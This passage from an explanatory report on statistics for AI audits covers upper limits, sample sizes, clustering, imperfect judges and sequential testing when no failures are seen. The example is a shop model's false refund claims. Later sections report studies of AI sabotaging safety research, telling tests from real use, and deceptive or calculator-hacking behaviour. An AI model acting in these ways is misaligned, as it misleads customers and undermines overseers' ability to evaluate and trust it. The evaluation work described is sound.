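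A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For the shop, that is 3/40, or 7.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, both when they read of a complication rate of zero and when they had not yet had a disastrous complication themselves.

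The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulators want companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials. The review points out that this can overstate how common a side effect is. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had the side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

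For the same reason, upper limits are a poor way to compare two fixes. Suppose one prompt has no hits in 40 cases and another has none in 400. Their limits are 7.2% and 0.75%, but this difference comes entirely from the amount of testing, so the second prompt is not necessarily better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as too pessimistic and warns that using it to compare interventions can lead to incoherent assessments.

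### Other methods for zero hits

The usual textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples. With no hits, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this interval for small tests of language models. Even with 100 cases, these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

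| Method | One-sided 95% upper limit after 0 hits in 40 |
|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 4.7% |
| Wilson | 6.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.0% |
| Exact | 7.2% |
| Rule of three | 7.5% |

The exact limit is safer than the Wilson limit for a claim that failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and recommend the Wilson or Bayesian intervals. This is good general advice, but their main simulations drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, and few audited failures are as common as most of those rates. If the true rate were 6.3%, which is the Wilson limit for 40 clean transcripts, a sample of 40 would still be clean about 7% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

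The auditor should also state whether the limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the exact limit to 8.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that replacing 0.05 in the formula changes the confidence level. For the shop, the one-sided limit is 5.6% at 90% confidence and 10.9% at 99%.

### How probable is it that the rate fell?

An upper limit does not give the probability that the rate fell. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior for each period. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. With uniform priors and the shop's data, the probability that the later rate is below the pooled earlier rate is:

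1 − (941/982) × (942/983) × … × (961/1002) ≈ 0.59

A probability of 59% can reflect a lot of evidence or very little, depending on the prior. If every later rate up to 100% is equally plausible, the chance that the later rate is below about 2% is only about 2% before anyone reads a transcript, and the 40 clean transcripts raise it to 59%.

| Prior for the later rate | Probability of a fall before the 40 transcripts | Afterwards |
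|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 59% |
| Jeffreys, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% | 9% | 80% |
| A rise and a fall equally likely, probably by less than a factor of seven | 50% | 77% |

The uniform prior gives an even stranger answer when the auditor compares May and June with March and April, with only a 19% probability that the later rate is lower. An auditor could misread this as an 81% chance that the new prompt made the model worse, although none of the 40 later transcripts contains a failure. With so few transcripts, the prior still gives considerable weight to rates of several per cent, far above the 0.28% of March and April.

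Using Fisher's exact test still implies a choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that the test matches a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. In the shop's case, these priors lean towards no failures before the change and constant failures after it. They give a 56% probability that the failure rate fell, which is 100% minus the test's p-value of 44%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For the shop, a candid prior would be based on how much a system prompt could plausibly change a failure rate of about 2%, so it would give very little weight to a later rate of 50%. The auditor should report the probability that the failure rate fell, both before and after taking the data into account,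 so that readers can see how much of the answer came from the prior.

### How many clean cases would be enough?

To bring the upper limit below a rate r without any hits, the auditor needs at least this many cases:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

This is 143 cases for the old rate of 2.08%, 287 for half that rate, and 1,077 for the March and April rate.

A plan that allows no hits can easily fail even if the fix worked. If the new prompt had halved the failure rate, the auditor would have only a 22% chance of finding no failures in 143 transcripts. If the rate were 0.28%, the chance would be 67%. It is often better to plan a larger sample and allow for a few hits.

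| Hits allowed | Cases needed for a limit below 2.08% | Cases needed for a limit below 1.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 287 |
| 1 | 226 | 454 |
| 2 | 301 | 603 |

With 301 cases and up to two hits allowed, the chance of success rises to 39% if the rate has halved, and to 95% if it is 0.28%. The auditor has to choose the number of cases and the number of hits allowed before reading the transcripts.

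*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, set out in advance what a result of zero would show. The researchers thought they could include 1,250 patients within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added a similarly sized group of patients who received other treatment. If some hits are likely even after a successful fix, an auditor likewise needs a comparison group more than a plan that depends on finding none.

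These sample sizes are calculated as if the old rate were exactly 2.08%, but that rate is an estimate from 20 hits in 960 transcripts, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 3.2%. With Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both periods, it takes 154 clean transcripts rather than 143 to show a fall. A similar calculation gives about 311 rather than 287 to show that the rate at least halved. The increases are small because the earlier sample is large.

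With March and April as the baseline, the uncertainty is much more serious. Those months have only one hit in 360 transcripts. If the rate never changed, that hit was equally likely to be in any of the transcripts from March onwards, so the chance that it would fall before 1 May is:

360 / (360 + n)

This drops to 5% only when n reaches 6,840, so the shop would need that many clean transcripts from after the change to show that the new prompt improved on the spring rate. If the logs contain more spring transcripts, adding them to the baseline would reduce this number.

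Ordinary sampling is even less practical for very rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. A batch of 512 runs, the size used for many of the paper's other measurements, would contain no failures about 96% of the time. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 0.58%, more than 70 times the measured rate.

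### Related cases and missed failures

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study found no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. In the shop's audit, the judge may have missed some failures, and the number of transcripts may exaggerate the amount of evidence.

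Suppose the 40 later transcripts came from only four customers, with ten each. As the Transluce user who supplied almost half the severe cases showed, one customer's transcripts may resemble one another. The within-user correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if a customer's transcripts are independent, and 1 if they all give the same result. With m transcripts per customer and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly:

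n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the shop's 40 transcripts are equivalent to about 11 independent cases (40/3.7). The upper limit therefore rises from 7.2% to roughly 24%.

This formula is meant for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no hits. Bowyer and colleagues use a model of clustered data that lets each group of cases have its own rate, and with the same correlation it gives a limit of about 16.5%. Either way, the limit is at least twice as high as for independent transcripts. Clustered standard errors, a common correction, don't help here because they are zero when there are no hits.

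The auditor can't estimate the correlation from 40 clean transcripts because they contain no failures to compare, but the 20 earlier failures can help. The correlation is probably low if they came from 20 different customers, and it is high if they all came from three. In a new audit, reading one transcript from each of 40 customers largely avoids the problem.

A judge that misses failures also raises the limit. If it finds 60% of them, the 7.2% is a limit on the failures it can detect, and the limit on all failures is:

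7.2% / 0.60 = 12%

If the transcripts also came from the four customers, the two corrections together would give about 40%.

The judge's 60% detection rate is an estimate. If the auditor tested the judge on 20 known failures and it found 12, its true detection rate could be as low as 39%, which would put the upper limit for 40 independent transcripts near 19%. But if the judge missed 40% of the failures in both periods, the true earlier rate was also higher, at about 3.5% rather than 2.08%, so the upper limit is still about three and a half times the earlier rate. Missed failures therefore matter more for a claim about how often the model now fails than for a claim about whether the rate fell.

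### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor might recalculate the upper limit after every transcript and stop as soon as it drops below 2.08%. The auditor would stop after 143 transcripts if there were no hits, after 226 with one, after 301 with two, and after 370 with three. Each of these limits is valid for an auditor who planned that sample size and checked once, but checking after every transcript gives the auditor several chances to be wrong. If the rate were still 2.08%, the chance of having falsely reported a fall would be 4.9% after 143 transcripts, 7.5% after 226, 9.3% after 301 and 10.7% after 370, and it would approach 100% if the auditor continued indefinitely.

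Choosing the starting point after seeing the results causes a similar error. At a constant rate of 2.08%, a sample of 1,000 transcripts has about a two in three chance of containing at least one clean run of 143. An auditor who notices such a run and calculates a limit from it is relying on something that often happens by chance. In the shop, the last 200 transcripts are all clean, which would give a limit of 1.5%, but most of them come from before the new prompt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that if auditors choose the counts or the passing rule after seeing results, they need to calculate the error rate for the combined procedure.

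The simplest solution is to fix the sample size and look once. Some statistical methods allow the auditor to look repeatedly, and they can be explained as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets before each transcript that it will be clean. To test a rate of 2.08%, the boldest bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.0208 after a clean transcript and by 0.0208 after a hit. If the true rate is 2.08%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average.

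In such a game, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The auditor can therefore check after every transcript and report a fall when the money reaches 20 euros. The size of the bet determines how long this takes.

| Hits so far | Planned sample, one look | Boldest bet | Half-size bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 146 | 290 |
| 1 | 226 | 335 | 355 |
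| 2 | 301 | 523 | 421 |

If there are no hits, the boldest bet requires only three extra transcripts, but a single hit almost wipes out the gambler's money. Smaller bets are slower at first but recover better after a hit. The auditor has to choose the bet in advance or spread the money over bets of many sizes. An even spread would need 219 clean transcripts.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use bets of this kind for a harder problem, which is to decide when a developer has tested an AI system long enough that the next session is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. They tried their method on coding sessions from *SWE-chat*, with 538 kinds of failure. With accurate labels for every session, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

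They also adapted the method for a cheap, unreliable judge. Relying on that judge alone could make testing stop too early, so a more accurate judge checks some of its verdicts. One version needed only 896 labels from the more accurate judge but took 8,943 sessions. This could suit an auditor who has plenty of transcripts but little expert time.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

An auditor who reads no transcripts will find no failures, but that is not evidence that there were none. A search that finds no failures is evidence of their absence if it would probably have found some had they existed. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist applies this test to the safety document for Claude Opus 4, asking whether a deceptive model would have produced the same reported results.

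If the new prompt removed the failure completely, all 40 of the shop's transcripts were certain to be clean. If it changed nothing, there was a 43% chance that they would be. The result is therefore 1/0.43, or 2.3, times as likely with a perfect fix as with a useless one. An auditor who had considered the two equally likely would now give the perfect fix a probability of 70%. No result from 40 transcripts could have favoured it more strongly. With 143 clean transcripts, the ratio would be about 20.

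Williams and colleagues planned a much stronger test for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Before looking at the real conversations, they assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They calculated that any kind with a rate of at least 0.00286% would very probably occur ten times or more in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. The audit found no new kinds, which is good evidence that none was that common, provided the audit does detect any kind that occurs ten times. The only evidence for that is one earlier success with calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour.

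Their limit is nearly seven times the one the rule of three gives for no hits in 700,000 conversations, because they didn't assume that the audit would notice a failure that occurred only once in the sample. Even a sample this large can't rule out rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 7% chance of appearing in it.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 297 artificial scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models sabotaged the research unprompted. The automatic judge flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed these flags to errors by the judge.

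If each scenario were one independent case, no hits in 297 would give an upper limit of 1.0% on the hit rate. That limit would apply only to situations like those in the test. The models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than usual. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work. In a second test, the models took over sessions in which sabotage had already begun, and Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time.

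How much a clean record can support also depends on the claim. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages that an AI agent must pass in order. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each stage, 40 in total. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test.

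When the claim is about past conversations rather than the model, the share of conversations examined also matters. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary, which means much more if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. If the shop had only 50 conversations after 1 May, and the auditor had read a random 40 of them and found no failures, the other 10 would probably contain at most one. That would help the shop decide whether to contact customers, but the upper limit on the model's future failure rate would still be 7.2%.

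### Wording the result

The table gives sentences for several possible results from the shop. All assume that the cases are independent, the sample size is fixed, and the judge and mix of cases stay the same throughout. Every row except the first makes the comparison with the 20 hits in 960 transcripts from before 1 May.

| Hits after 1 May | Justification | Sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|
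| 0 in 40, compared with March and April | An unchanged rate would give no hits 89% of the time | "We have no evidence either way on whether the new prompt improved on the spring rate." |
| 0 in 40 | An unchanged rate would give no hits 43% of the time | "We found no failures, but 40 transcripts are too few to show a fall. The rate could be as high as 7.2%." |
| 0 in 100 | With an unchanged rate, all 20 hits would come before 1 May about 14% of the time | "The results suggest a fall in the failure rate, but chance could explain them." |
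| 0 in 154 | The same probability is just below 5% | "The failure rate was lower after 1 May than before it (95% confidence)." |
| 0 in 311, or 2 in 700 | Even if the rate had exactly halved, so few later hits would occur less than 5% of the time | "The failure rate fell by at least half (95% confidence)." |

The last two sentences state only that the rate fell, not that the new prompt lowered it. Either could be true even if the prompt had no effect, because most of the shop's failures had stopped by the start of March. No number of clean transcripts would justify writing that the model no longer makes false refund claims.

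With independent transcripts and a reliable judge, a fair summary of this audit would be: "We examined 40 transcripts from May and June and found no false refund claims. The failure rate in those months was probably below 7.2%. It was 2.08% from January to April, but 0.28% in March and April. We cannot tell from these transcripts whether the new prompt helped." If the 40 transcripts came instead from four customers, the auditor should replace 7.2% with 24% and give the number of customers.
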